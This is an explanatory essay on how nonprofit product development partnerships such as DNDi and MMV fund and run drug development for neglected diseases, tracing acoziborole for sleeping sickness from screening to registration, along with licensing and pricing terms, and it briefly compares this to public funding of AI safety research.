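# Product development partnerships for neglected diseases, and what they suggest about funding AI safety research

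## Why some research is left undone and two ways to pay for it

A product development partnership (PDP) is a nonprofit that manages a portfolio of medicines, vaccines or diagnostic tests for poor populations. Donors supply the money, while companies and universities supply laboratories, chemical compounds and factories. Anderson (2026), in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*, counts around a dozen dating from the turn of the century. The Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV), the TB Alliance and the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) are among the best known. PDPs work on neglected diseases, which mainly affect people too poor for sales to repay the cost of developing a treatment.

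Governments have also tried to get ordinary companies to do the same research by offering them tax breaks. Governments that want more research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice. They can fund mission-driven organizations modeled on the drug partnerships, or give tax subsidies to the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

### A market without buyers

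Tsetse flies spread sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease that kills almost everyone who goes untreated. In the late 1990s doctors still relied on melarsoprol, an arsenic-based drug that killed roughly one patient in 20. Anderson writes that a safer drug existed, but its manufacturer had stopped making it in 1995 because it was unprofitable.

An invented example shows the arithmetic behind such decisions. Take two diseases, each with 200,000 new patients a year, and suppose a drug for either one costs $800 million to develop, including failures, which is close to a standard industry estimate from the early 2000s. Patients with the first disease have insurance that pays $5,000 for a course of treatment, so if all of them get the drug, sales are $1 billion a year. Patients with the second disease depend on a health ministry that can pay $5 a course. Sales are then $1 million a year, or $10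 million over ten years of patent protection, which leaves the company $790 million short before manufacturing costs. To recover the development cost in those ten years, it would have to charge $400 a course. Trouiller, Olliaro and colleagues (2002), in *Drug Development For Neglected Diseases*, put health spending in sub-Saharan Africa at about $6 a person a year, including medicines.

The second drug might still be excellent value for the world. If every course saved a life, it would save 2 million people at $400 each. But none of that value would appear in the company's accounts, and its shareholders could fairly ask why it had spent the money. Writers on global health call this a market failure, because the treatment is worth far more than it costs but nobody who would benefit can pay for it.

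Drug sales follow the same pattern. Health economists measure the burden of a disease in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Trouiller and colleagues calculated that drug sales in 1999 came to $307 per DALY for non-infectious respiratory diseases and $3 for tropical diseases.

How big a market a company needs depends on the company's size. *A Breakthrough in R&D for Neglected Diseases* (Moran, 2005) reports that large companies want peak sales of around $500 million a year before they invest. Small firms can manage with much less. Zentaris, which developed the drug miltefosine for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis, told Moran that a market too small for a big company suited a firm of its size quite well. It is therefore a simplification to say that neglected diseases have "no market", since some small firms will work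 on malaria and tuberculosis without any public support. Very few other diseases of the poor have markets large enough for that.

### From compound to medicine

Most of the cost of developing a new drug is money spent on candidates that fail. Development starts with discovery, in which scientists search for or create compounds that might act on a disease. In preclinical testing, they try the promising ones on cells and animals to learn whether the compounds are safe enough to give to people. Human trials follow. According to *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung*, Phase I generally tests rising doses in a few healthy volunteers, mainly for safety; Phase II is a small trial in patients to assess effect and dosage; and Phase III tests the chosen dose in a larger group of patients. The last stage is registration, when a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration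 (FDA) decides whether the developer may sell the drug.

Attrition is the share of projects that fail at each stage. Most compounds fail early. *From Lab Bench to Bedside* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2014) estimates that 5,000 to 10,000 drop out for every drug the FDA approves. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 80% to 91% of candidates that reached Phase I failed in each period since the 1960s. Several of its authors belong to groups that oppose animal testing and have a reason to stress failure, but industry data show no better results. *Clinical development rates are falling* (pharmaphorum) puts the chance of approval from Phase I at 10.4% in 2014 and 6.7% more recently.

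Drugs for infections have somewhat better odds. To forecast what the neglected disease pipeline would yield, Pedrique, Strub-Wourgaft and colleagues (2013), in *The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases (2000–11)*, assumed that 70% of new molecules pass Phase I, 50% pass Phase II, 65% pass Phase III and 95% then win registration. For an old drug with a new use they assumed 80% at each phase and no loss at registration. Multiplying those rates gives the number of survivors from 100 candidates:

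| Stage | New molecule | Old drug, new use |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Phase I | 100 | 100 |
| Pass Phase I | 70 | 80 |
| Pass Phase II | 35 | 64 |
| Pass Phase III | 23 | 51 |
| Win registration | 22 | 51 |

A donor who backs a single new molecule at Phase I will therefore end up with nothing nearly four times in five. This is why it makes sense to fund many projects at once and to have someone competent choose among them. It also explains the appeal of reworking old drugs, which is less risky as well as quicker and cheaper.

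Drugs for neglected diseases also take longer to develop. In the United States in the 1990s, their clinical development took 8.8 years on average, compared with 5.4 years for other drugs, a lag that Trouiller and colleagues attribute to limited funding. Basic science was much less of an obstacle. Biologists already knew a great deal about the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, Chagas disease and leishmaniasis, but *New Drugs for Neglected Diseases* describes how most of the research stopped at publication or stalled partway through drug development.

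### Counting the missing drugs

Trouiller and colleagues searched Medline, an index of medical papers, and the databases of the US and European regulators for new chemical entities (drugs with an active molecule that regulators had not approved before) that reached the market between 1975 and 1999. Of the 1,393 they found, 13 were for tropical diseases and three were for tuberculosis. Together these made up about 1% of the new drugs, although the diseases accounted for 11.4% of the world's disease burden. There were 18 projects in development for neglected diseases, compared with an estimated 2,100 compounds in clinical trials for everything else. When a working group on neglected diseases asked the 20 largest drug companies about their spending, 11 replied, and eight of those had spent nothing in the previous year on sleeping sickness, Chagas disease or leishmaniasis.

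The well-known figure of 16 is uncertain. Cohen, Dibner and Wilson (2010), in *Development of and Access to Products for Neglected Diseases*, repeated the count by the same method and got 32. They also found that five of the original 16 were not approved in those years. Much of the difference comes from tuberculosis, for which they found 12 drugs and the earlier count had three. The conclusion still holds, since 32 out of 1,393 is only 2.3%, and Cohen and colleagues themselves call the period a bad one however the drugs are counted.

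Pedrique and colleagues, several of whom worked for DNDi, did the follow-up for 2000 to 2011. Regulators and the World Health Organization (WHO) approved or recommended 850 new products, of which 37, or 4%, were for neglected diseases. This 4% measures something different from the earlier 1%, although later accounts sometimes compare the two as a sign of progress, as Julião (2019) does in *Neglected diseases continue to require attention despite progress*. The 850 products include vaccines, new formulations and new uses of old drugs, and 25 of the 37 were old drugs in a new form or role. Among new chemical entities alone, four of 336, or 1.2%, were for neglected diseases, almost exactly the rate of the previous quarter-century. Three of the four were for malaria and one was for diarrhoeal disease. None was for tuberculosis or any of the 17 diseases on WHO's list of neglected tropical diseases.

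That count is weak evidence about the partnerships, however, because developing a drug takes more than 13 years on average, and the oldest of the three large partnerships was 12 years old in 2011. Julião reports the next count, in which eight of 256 new drugs from January 2012 to September 2018 were products for neglected diseases. Two of the eight, bedaquiline for tuberculosis and tafenoquine for a form of malaria, were new chemical entities.

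### Paying a nonprofit to get the product made

Public money can support drug development through "push" or "pull" measures. Push measures, such as grants to a PDP or tax relief for a company, fund research before anyone knows whether it will work. Pull measures, such as a promise to buy the finished drug, pay out if the research succeeds.

Grants replace the missing sales revenue. A nonprofit funded by donors doesn't need to recover $800 million from patients, so it can choose drugs by how useful they would be rather than how well they would sell. It still needs chemists, trial sites and factories, and gets most of these from partners. Moran, who uses the older term public-private partnership, defines these organizations as nonprofits with a public health purpose that drive drug development together with industry.

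MMV was one of the first. It opened on 3 November 1999 with $4 million from the governments of Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, the World Bank and the Rockefeller Foundation, according to Devex's *Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV)*. The TB Alliance followed in February 2000, after a meeting in Cape Town. *Cape Town hosts confab for new TB drug alliance* describes it as the Rockefeller Foundation's idea, but the declaration by the Working Alliance for TB Drug Development (2000) lists many other organizations, including the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the Indian subsidiary of the drug company Novartis and the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association. No tuberculosis drug was in clinical development at the time, according to the TB Alliance's *Who we are*. The Gates Foundation committed $25 million over five years that September, according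 to its grant record, *TB Alliance* (2000).

Trouiller and colleagues thought that partnerships existed for malaria and tuberculosis because these diseases had some claim on rich countries' attention and offered industry a potential market. They doubted that the same approach would reach diseases with neither advantage. They were writing as members of an MSF working group that was exploring a nonprofit for those diseases. According to DNDi, MSF set aside part of its 1999 Nobel Peace Prize award for the problem, and the plan became DNDi in 2003. MSF lists six founding partners: itself, the Institut Pasteur in France, the Indian Council of Medical Research, the Kenya Medical Research Institute, Malaysia's health ministry and Brazil's Oswaldo Cruz Foundation. A WHO-based research programme on tropical diseases joined as a scientific observer. Bernard Pécoul, DNDi's first executive director,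 said that patients were dying because "as consumers they do not provide a viable market for pharmaceutical products".

### Lowering the cost of research through the tax system

An R&D tax credit is a cut in a company's tax bill, or a payment to the company, in proportion to its qualifying research spending. The term often also covers enhanced deductions, which let a company subtract more from its taxable profit than it spent on the research.

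Suppose a government offers a credit of 25%, so that the $800 million drug costs its developer $600 million. No credit below 98.75% would make it worth developing a drug for the disease with $10 million in sales. For the disease with insured patients, the company was going ahead anyway, so the treasury gives up $200 million and gets no extra research. The credit changes the company's decision only if it expects to earn between $600 million and $800 million from a drug after production costs. At $700 million, for example, the credit turns a loss of $100 million into a gain of $100 million, and the work begins. A subsidy has additionality when it leads to research that would not have happened without it. Grants can lack additionality too, if a donor pays a partnership for something a company would have done unaided. Moran judged in 2005 that this was mostly not happening, and that large companies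 would probably not have taken part without the partnerships.

Orphan drug laws give some evidence of how well tax credits work when there is no market. They reward companies that develop drugs for rare diseases with tax credits and a period of exclusive sales. The laws have a good reputation in the United States, where buyers can pay the resulting high prices. Treatment for Gaucher's disease, a rare inherited disorder, cost about $150,000 a year. But Trouiller and colleagues found that by 2002 no company had developed and marketed a drug for a neglected disease through the American or European laws. *Profits First, Health Second* estimates that in 2021 companies still spent only $0.58 on research for each person with a neglected tropical disease, compared with about $100 for each person with a rare disease. The United Kingdom has aimed tax relief directly at neglected diseases through its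 vaccine research relief.

Tax relief has advantages. The company picks the project and risks some of its own money, so it has a reason to stop when the results are poor, and officials don't have to judge which molecules look promising. With a grant, the donors bear the whole loss and have to trust the nonprofit's judgement. Moran reported that the general view in 2005 was that the partnerships were inexperienced and might use up public money without delivering, and that the multinational companies had the real skill in drug development.

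AI safety research, which tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, may have a similar gap. Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, finds a better way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. Its customers benefit, and they pay for the product. But rival companies can copy the method once it is public, and people who have never bought anything from any developer are safer too. Neither group pays the company that did the work, so a company that considers only its own revenue will do less of this research than its total benefit to society would justify. Nonprofits already do some of it. A patient with sleeping sickness would buy the drug if they had the money, whereas a bystander to an AI accident is not a customer at all, however rich. The gap is also less complete than it is for neglected diseases, because businesses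 will not keep paying for a model that leaks their files or takes actions nobody asked for, which gives frontier developers some commercial reason to make their models safe. Much safety research is therefore probably close to the middle case in the tax example, where a subsidy might pay for new work or for work the company had already planned, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

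## How a partnership chooses and runs its projects

A PDP usually begins a project with a target product profile, a written list of what the new product must do, for whom and at what price. It then looks for compounds that might meet these requirements, develops several at the same time and drops those that don't meet them. Acoziborole, a single-dose treatment for sleeping sickness that DNDi began developing in the late 2000s, went through all these steps before the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) registered it in June 2026.

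### Deciding what the drug must do

In 2009 DNDi and its partners introduced NECT, a replacement for melarsoprol that combines nifurtimox tablets with infusions of eflornithine, the safer drug whose production had stopped in 1995. NECT kills far fewer patients than melarsoprol did, but each patient needs 14 infusions over a week as well as ten days of tablets, so patients have to be treated in a hospital. *Treatment options for second-stage gambiense human African trypanosomiasis* (Eperon, Balasegaram and colleagues, 2014) reports that a kit for four patients weighs 39 kilograms. Doctors also had to take fluid from the patient's spine to see whether the parasite had reached the brain, because the early and late stages of the disease needed different drugs.

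The profile for a better drug follows from these problems, and Eperon and colleagues list its requirements alongside NECT's performance. The disease has two forms, gambiense and rhodesiense, and gambiense accounts for more than 95% of cases.

| Requirement | Ideal | Acceptable | NECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the disease | Both | Gambiense only | Gambiense only |
| Stage | Early and late | Late only in practice | Late only in practice |
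| Cured after 18 months | Over 95% | For experts to decide | 96.5% |
| Deaths possibly due to the drug | Under 0.1% | Under 1% | 1.2% |
| Course by mouth | Under 7 days, once a day | 10 days, up to three times a day | 10 days, plus 7 days of infusions |
| Cost of a course | Under €30 | Under €100, or €200 if very good otherwise | €288 |

With a list like this, a partnership can settle many arguments in advance. It can rule out a compound that works only as an infusion, however well it kills the parasite, or one that would cost €500 a course. Taylor and Smith (2020), who drew on interviews with 25 staff members and partners of three PDPs, write in *Product Development Partnerships* that DNDi draws up its profiles with its partners and, where possible, patient representatives. The developers of sleeping sickness drugs have regularly revised their profiles. Revisions make sense as the disease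 and the available drugs change, but a team could also use them to relax a requirement that its favourite compound has just failed.

### Finding and improving a compound

Acoziborole came out of work on other diseases at Anacor Pharmaceuticals, a small Californian firm. Anacor had a collection of boron-based compounds, some of which worked against fungi, bacteria and inflammation. According to DNDi, Anacor screened the collection against the sleeping sickness parasite with help from the University of California, San Francisco, and found a promising family, the oxaboroles. It then approached DNDi, which was looking for compounds to develop.

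In this kind of screen, a laboratory puts living parasites into small wells on a plastic plate, adds a different compound or dose to each well, and checks about three days later which parasites are still alive. *SCYX-7158, an Orally-Active Benzoxaborole* (Jacobs, Nare and colleagues, 2011) reports that some oxaboroles stopped the parasites growing at a concentration of 0.02 micrograms per millilitre.

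To become a drug, a compound that works on a plate must also survive the gut and the liver. To cure late-stage sleeping sickness, it must also get from the blood into the brain and stay there long enough. In 2007 DNDi set up a group of laboratories to improve compounds in these ways, centred on Scynexis, a contract research company in North Carolina. *New Drug Candidates and Innovation for HAT* (Ribeill, 2011), by Scynexis's chief executive, lists 19 people working on the project full time: 15 at Scynexis, two biologists at Pace University in New York and two project managers at DNDi. The chemists altered the molecules piece by piece and the biologists tested each new version.

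DNDi (2011) put the cost of discovery and preclinical work at about €11 million. The money paid for making roughly 400 compounds, screening another 330 and testing the best ones in animals. The count in a later DNDi summary is more than 1,000 compounds, perhaps because it includes ones Anacor had already screened.

One early favourite, SCYX-6759, cured mice with late-stage infections when the researchers injected it twice a day for two weeks, but cured only some of them when given by mouth for one week. Jacobs and colleagues found that about 12 hours after each dose, the amount in the brain fell below the level that stops the parasite. They tried several ways to keep the drug in the brain longer, and adding two small carbon groups at one position on the molecule worked best. The new compound, SCYX-7158, worked by mouth at an eighth of the daily dose at which SCYX-6759 had partly failed. The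 test was demanding, since a mouse had to stay free of parasites for at least 180 days to count as cured. DNDi chose SCYX-7158, later named acoziborole, for preclinical development in late 2009.

The chemists then had to find another way to make it. Pharmaceutical Outsourcing's *Moving a Neglected Disease NCE from Grams to Kilos* explains that the original synthesis was good enough for laboratory tests but unsuitable for larger quantities.

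### Working without laboratories

DNDi has no laboratories or factories. The *Sleeping Sickness Background Document* (2011) describes DNDi's part in the project as coordinating the process from discovery to clinical trials and securing the money. Taylor and Smith call this a virtual model, and report that DNDi likes to compare itself to the "conductor of a virtual orchestra". A few PDPs have laboratories, but many depend on others for all their research and manufacturing.

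The main saving is in fixed costs. Ribeill names 17 companies and university groups that worked on acoziborole before it reached patients. For example, Advinus tested whether it was toxic to rats and dogs, the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute tried it on the parasite strains that infect people, and Penn Pharma prepared it for the first human trial. DNDi needed most of these skills for only a short time. If it had owned an animal laboratory, it would have kept paying for the building and staff between projects, and might have continued weak projects to keep the staff busy. Partners can also supply things a small nonprofit would struggle to buy. Between 2012 and 2018, DNDi got 57% of the compounds it screened free of charge.

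This arrangement makes DNDi dependent on other organizations. Pfizer bought Anacor in 2016, and DNDi now lists Scynexis's part in the work under Cambrex, the second new name since the project began. A new owner may lose interest in a disease or let go of the chemists who know the compound best. DNDi therefore negotiates licences that it can pass on to other contractors. It also needs staff who can judge the quality of work in fields where they do no experiments themselves. In this project, two DNDi managers oversaw 17 research groups.

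### Building a portfolio and stopping projects

DNDi developed acoziborole alongside projects that were meant to finish sooner. Taylor and Smith describe a portfolio with projects of one to three years, three to five years and six to 15 years, so that patients get some improvement while the slower research continues. For sleeping sickness, the quick project was NECT, which used existing drugs, and the long-term project was acoziborole. Between them was fexinidazole, an old compound that researchers rediscovered while reviewing a family of similar chemicals. DNDi's *Sleeping sickness* (2026) dates that discovery to 2005 and the favourable opinion from European regulators to 2018, so even this route, which was meant to be faster, took 13 years.

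Animal tests suggested that acoziborole would stay in the human body for a long time. This helps a single dose to work, but if the drug turned out to be harmful, doctors could not remove it. DNDi and its partners therefore found two related backup compounds that they expected the body to clear faster. In 2013 DNDi put both on hold because its other sleeping sickness projects were going well.

PDPs make decisions like this at set points, typically before preclinical testing, the first human trial and each larger trial. Managers compare the results with the target product profile, and scientific advisers recommend whether to continue, pause or stop. People who have spent years on a compound are badly placed to make that judgement alone. *Product development programs for neglected tropical diseases* (Hussaarts, van der Weijde and colleagues, 2017) describes expert meetings as crucial to such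 programmes.

Under the success rates that Pedrique and colleagues assumed for new molecules, a candidate entering Phase I has about a 21.6% chance of reaching registration. A partnership would therefore need between four and five candidates, on average, for each approval (1 ÷ 0.216). But if it started with exactly five, it would still have a 30% chance of getting no approvals (0.784⁵). It would need ten to have at least a 90% chance of one or more approvals.

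Some candidates will also fail before they reach Phase I. Assuming, for illustration, that half do, one approval takes about nine preclinical candidates on average, and a 90% chance of at least one approval takes about 20. These estimates assume that failures are independent, but compounds from the same chemical family may share a fault, so ten oxaboroles would be more likely to all fail than ten unrelated molecules.

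A project that fails late costs much more than one that fails early. Suppose that a Phase I trial costs €2 million, a Phase II trial €8 million and a Phase III trial €30 million. These figures are invented, and the success rates are the same as before.

| Stage | Candidates entering | Cost of each trial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 10 | €2 million | €20 million |
| Phase II | 7 | €8 million | €56 million |
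| Phase III | 3.5 | €30 million | €105 million |
| Approved | 2.2 | | €181 million |

Each approval costs about €84 million, more than half of which goes to Phase III. If the partnership stops a doomed project after Phase I instead of after Phase III, it saves €38 million, enough to take nearly four other candidates through the first two phases.

However, nobody knows for certain which projects will fail, and stopping a good one is expensive too. At the start of Phase III, continuing costs the partnership €30 million, while replacing a lost approval would cost about €84 million. The partnership should therefore continue if the chance of approval is above 30 ÷ 84, or about 36%. The average candidate at that point has a 62% chance, so advisers should stop only those that look much worse than average. The threshold is even lower if they count the years patients would wait for a replacement.

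### Testing acoziborole in patients

Acoziborole entered human trials in 2012. According to DNDi, researchers running the Phase I study in France gave single doses to 128 healthy volunteers of sub-Saharan African origin and chose a dose of 960 milligrams, taken once as three tablets. The drug stayed in the body so long that doctors monitored the volunteers for up to 210 days, and the study didn't finish until 2015.

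The main trial, which combined Phases II and III, enrolled 208 patients aged 15 or older at ten hospitals in the DRC and Guinea between October 2016 and March 2019 (Betu Kumeso, Mutombo Kalonji and colleagues, 2023, *Efficacy and safety of acoziborole in patients with human African trypanosomiasis*). Of these, 167 had late-stage disease and 41 had early- or intermediate-stage disease. Every patient received acoziborole, stayed in hospital for 15 days and returned for checks over 18 months, including further lumbar punctures to look for parasites and signs of inflammation.

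There were too few patients to assign some at random to NECT and compare the two groups, as a trial like this ordinarily would. Countries reported 2,110 cases of gambiense sleeping sickness in 2016 and 565 in 2020. DNDi first hoped to recruit 350 people but later cut the target to 210. The investigators based the size of the late-stage group on how many people they could realistically enrol in two years, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) advised them to do without a control group.

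After 18 months, the treatment had succeeded in 159 of the 167 late-stage patients, or 95.2%, and in all of the other 41. In earlier studies, NECT had succeeded in 354 of 376 patients, or 94%. This comparison is weaker than a randomized one because the patients, hospitals and methods differed. Still, the disease is so deadly that very few of the 159 would probably have recovered without treatment. The investigators also counted patients who died of any cause or disappeared as failures, and only three of the eight failures were relapses. Several authors worked for DNDi, which gave them a stake in the result, but the hospitals recorded the microscope tests on video, so other people can check them.

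The trial could establish much less about rare harms. Investigators linked side effects to the drug in 29 patients, all the effects were mild or moderate, and none of the four deaths was attributed to the drug. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something happens to none of *n* people, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 208 people that is 1.4%, higher than even the "acceptable" death rate in the target product profile.

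DNDi therefore ran a larger safety trial among people who had a positive blood test for sleeping sickness but no visible parasites. It planned to give acoziborole to 900 people and a placebo to 300, and finished recruiting in 2023. If the drug killed none of the 900, the upper limit would fall to about 0.33%, which would be well within the acceptable range but too high to show that the drug meets the ideal of 0.1%.

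### From the trial to registration

DNDi ran the main trial, and its partner Sanofi, a French drug company, handled the application to regulators. The application went through EU-M4all, a procedure in which the EMA assesses medicines for use outside the European Union. The agency's scientific committee gave a favourable opinion on 27 February 2026. The opinion is expert advice for other countries and doesn't by itself allow anyone to sell or give out the drug there.

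DNDi had complained about this kind of route in 2011. It argued that African regulators often waited for a Western decision before they started work, and that Western regulators knew less about tropical diseases and did not answer to African patients. The DRC registered acoziborole less than four months after the European decision, and DNDi announced the registration on 12 June 2026. The registration covers both stages of gambiense sleeping sickness in people aged 12 or older who weigh at least 40 kilograms. The DRC reported 330 cases in 2024, more than half of Africa's total. Other affected countries can now use the two decisions in their own reviews. Sanofi is donating the drug through WHO, so patients will get it free.

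Acoziborole is far more convenient than the profile required. When the search began, an oral drug that could cure the late stage in one dose seemed a remote prospect, according to *New Drugs for Human African Trypanosomiasis*. Its success rate of 95.2% is just above the ideal of 95%, although the margin of error runs from 91.2% to 97.7%. The drug does not yet meet other parts of the ideal. Cal, Keller and colleagues are still doing laboratory work to extend it to the rhodesiense form (*Winning the endgame against sleeping sickness*, 2026). Children under six, or under 20 kilograms, still need infusions and lumbar punctures, and DNDi has tested acoziborole in 35 children in the hope of changing that.

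More than 16 years passed between the choice of compound and its registration. The main trial, including follow-up, took less than four of those years. Another five and a half passed between the last patient's final visit and the EMA opinion, and DNDi spent part of that time on the larger safety trial.

### Where the process breaks down

A partnership can have too few candidates. Taylor and Smith report that DNDi began by moving candidates forward one at a time, then quickly changed its approach. At a success rate of 21.6%, a partnership that develops one candidate at a time should expect between three and four failures before its first success. If each takes three years to fail, patients wait about 11 years before work starts on the drug that will help them.

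DNDi's portfolio still has few new compounds for some diseases. *R&D Portfolio December 2024* (DNDi, 2024) lists at least six for leishmaniasis, but only one for sleeping sickness that DNDi had not yet delivered, acoziborole. DNDi took two new molecules for sleeping sickness into human trials, fexinidazole and acoziborole, and both succeeded. Under the assumed success rates, the chance of both succeeding was less than 5%. DNDi may have been lucky, or those rates may be too pessimistic for this disease, and two drugs are too few to tell. Either way, other partnerships should not plan on the same result.

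Trials in remote places are slow and easily disrupted. The acoziborole trial had seven hospitals ready in 2016 but recruited only 11 patients by the end of the year. DNDi closed one site in 2017 and opened others, including one in Guinea, and had recruited 189 patients by the end of 2018. The trial also needed rules for how to count people who fled from armed conflict. Poor medical care made the safety results harder to interpret. Three babies died after their mothers became pregnant within six months of treatment. One was born after a complicated delivery in which the mother waited ten hours for help. The investigators found causes unrelated to the drug for the other two deaths.

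Trials become even harder to run as control of the disease improves, because fewer patients are left to enrol. DNDi has responded mainly by maintaining a network of local researchers and health officials. It helped found the HAT Platform in the DRC in 2005 to build trial capacity, and several of the hospitals that tested acoziborole had already taken part in the fexinidazole trials.

Specialist staff are scarce as well. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* links the shortage of skills in this field to its limited funding. Fabienne Benoist, a regulatory specialist, told DNDi that some multinational companies are reconsidering their work on infectious diseases, which leaves fewer regulatory experts in the field. Regulatory work is complicated, since a developer that wants to test or register one drug in three countries may face three sets of requirements. Even after a drug is registered,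 patients can miss out on it if their country doesn't update its treatment guidelines.

### Sharing staff and knowledge

DNDi, MMV and the Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP), which develops treatments for drug-resistant infections, signed a cooperation agreement on 8 June 2026. Swissinfo's *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks* connects the agreement to falling budgets. The three remain separate organizations, and the agreement commits them only to exploring what else they could pool, mainly in research and development. DNDi says they will also campaign together for the nonprofit model.

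Two shared teams, or "platforms", are examples of this. DNDi and GARDP already had a joint manufacturing platform, whose specialists work out how to make a drug's active ingredient and turn it into a finished product, then how to do both on a larger scale. Acoziborole's chemists, for example, had to scale up from grams to kilograms. A small partnership may need such expertise urgently for one product and then hardly at all for a year or two, so sharing it makes sense.

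DNDi and MMV launched a joint regulatory platform on 17 June 2026, with Benoist as head of regulatory affairs for both. According to DNDi, the staff plan the clinical data that regulators will need for individual products, and they also track rule changes across countries and present common positions to regulators and WHO. The two organizations had previously done much of this work separately, which duplicated some effort.

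It is too early to know whether the regulatory platform will shorten registration times, as its founders hope. It plausibly could, because someone who has just taken a malaria drug through a country's regulator will know a good deal that helps with a drug for sleeping sickness. But sharing staff could cause delays if both partnerships need the same person at once. Neither platform will do much about the shortage of drug candidates or the difficulty of finding patients, which delayed acoziborole's main trial.

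## What companies contribute and what the contracts require

DNDi and MMV can share regulatory staff, but they still depend on contracts with companies. The company supplies compounds, data, scientists and experience in manufacturing and regulation, while the partnership supplies money, knowledge of the disease and a network of hospitals that can run trials. In exchange, the company accepts binding access terms on price, supply and licensing in poor countries.

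### What each side brings

The search for a new drug often starts with a library of compounds that a company has usually built up while working on other diseases. Jakobsen, Wang and Nwaka (2011), in *Innovative Partnerships for Drug Discovery against Neglected Diseases*, call the shortage of good libraries a recurring difficulty in this field. They describe one way around it, a partnership that began in 2009. The Danish company Novo Nordisk supplied compounds and advice, a public screening centre in Shanghai tested the compounds, and a WHO-based programme supplied the target molecules and paid for African scientists to train at the centre.

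DNDi at first negotiated with companies one at a time for access to their compound libraries. In 2015 it set up the NTD Drug Discovery Booster with eight companies, including AbbVie, AstraZeneca and Takeda. DNDi starts with a "seed", a compound that has some effect on a parasite, and the companies search their own collections for related compounds that work better. If the seed belongs to DNDi or to nobody, the companies agree with DNDi not to patent the results. If it belongs to one of the companies, that company licenses the results to DNDi for Chagas disease and leishmaniasis and stays free to use them for anything else.

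Staff time, compounds and other in-kind contributions are hard to value. DNDi's *2025 Financial Report* says that DNDi records only the contributions that partners agree to declare and auditors can check, and lists them in the notes to the accounts instead of counting them as income. DNDi also leaves out discounts. If a laboratory does €100,000 of tests for free, DNDi can record a gift of €100,000, but if the laboratory charges €20,000 for the same tests, DNDi records no gift. The declared figures are therefore too low, which matters for any estimate of what a drug really cost. Companies also pay DNDi some cash. In 2024 it received €3.5 million in contributions and reimbursements, mainly from Novartis, Sanofi and two other health organizations.

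The partnership mainly helps the company by making the project cheaper and less risky. Michelle Childs, DNDi's director of policy advocacy, said that "we de-risk elements and lower some of the costs", for example in clinical trials (Cullinan, 2023, *DNDi Offers Model for Pandemic Accord Negotiators*). DNDi can also recruit patients in places where few companies have ever worked, as it did for acoziborole.

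### Patents and licences

DNDi originally hoped to do without patents. In an early account of the organization, Banerji and Pecoul wrote that most of its collaborators found it "novel and bizarre" to put a potentially commercial drug in the public domain. Its present policy is more flexible. When nobody holds rights over the technology behind a project, DNDi tries to keep the results free of such rights, and most of its agreements with universities include terms to that effect. When a company owns the compound, DNDi asks for a licence.

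DNDi's *Implementing Article 9.5 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) sets out the terms of that licence in an annex. The report as a whole is advice to governments, which under the agreement must adopt policies on attaching access terms to the public money they spend on developing pandemic products. DNDi asks for a licence that is:

- royalty-free, so that payments to the patent owner don't raise the price;
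- sublicensable, so that DNDi can pass its rights to a manufacturer;
- non-exclusive, so that other researchers and manufacturers can get licences as well.

DNDi also asks its partner to give up regulatory exclusivity. In some countries, regulators bar rivals for several years from relying on the original company's trial data, which can keep cheaper copies off the market even without a patent.

MMV leaves more ownership with the company. In a 2016 submission to a United Nations panel on access to medicines, Lucard and Fonteilles-Drabek, writing for MMV, explain that nobody owns the results of its earliest research. Once a compound looks promising, MMV or its partners often patent it. If a drug company is involved, it usually becomes the owner and must accept access terms in return.

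MMV argues that companies won't put their skills into a drug that anyone may copy. It adds that a patent could be used to stop a factory from selling a substandard version, and that nobody has used the patents on its drugs to block generic copies. MMV needs the goodwill of patent owners, so it is not neutral, and it concedes in its submission that patents have delayed or prevented other health products. But a nonprofit can have its own reasons for wanting a patent. A developer that publishes everything loses control over price and distribution, according to a paper summarized in DNDi's *Enabling equitable and affordable access to novel therapeutics for pandemic preparedness*. The paper's proposal is to take out as few patents as possible and license them very freely.

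### Diseases and countries

A licence also defines the diseases and countries it covers. The presentation *IP Management/Tech Transfer Strategies for Improved Global Health* (2009) describes MMV as taking the rights it needs to develop malaria drugs and supply them where malaria is common. Its company partners keep all other rights, so a company loses very little if its compound also turns out to treat, say, a skin disease in rich countries.

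DNDi tries to have its contracts cover every country where the disease is common, whatever the country's income, because otherwise a poor patient with Chagas disease in a middle-income country might have to pay a commercial price. It doesn't always succeed. Entasis Therapeutics, an American firm, developed zoliflodacin, an antibiotic for gonorrhoea, with DNDi and its sister organization GARDP. According to GARDP's *Entasis Therapeutics and the Global Antibiotic Research Development Partnership*, the nonprofit side would get exclusive rights in most low- and middle-income countries, while Entasis kept the high-income markets.

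Law Insider's *DNDi Territory Sample Clauses* reproduces part of the signed contract, which names a group of "additional countries" that could go to either DNDi or Entasis. A country in this group goes to DNDi if that country has contributed enough money or in-kind support to the drug's development, or has made a binding promise to do so. Otherwise it goes to Entasis. The contract also sets deadlines. If DNDi doesn't win approval in one of its additional countries in time, Entasis may take over that country. If Entasis does nothing to seek approval in one of its own, DNDi may ask for that country. The terms slightly favour Entasis, which only has to start seeking approval, while DNDi has to win it.

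### Price

DNDi's contracts require pricing on an "affordable basis", which they define as the lowest sustainable price. The price may include only the full cost of production, the direct cost of distribution and a reasonable margin. It can't include the cost of past research, because donors and the company have already paid for that. The company in the earlier example needed $400 a course to recover its research costs, but under this definition it could charge only a little more than the cost of making and delivering the pills.

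Suppose a course of treatment costs $2.00 to make and $0.50 to distribute, and DNDi and the manufacturer agree on a 10% margin. The manufacturer then finds a cheaper process.

| Per course | Old process | Cheaper process |
|---|---|---|
| Production | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| Distribution | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Margin of 10% | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| Price | $2.75 | $2.20 |

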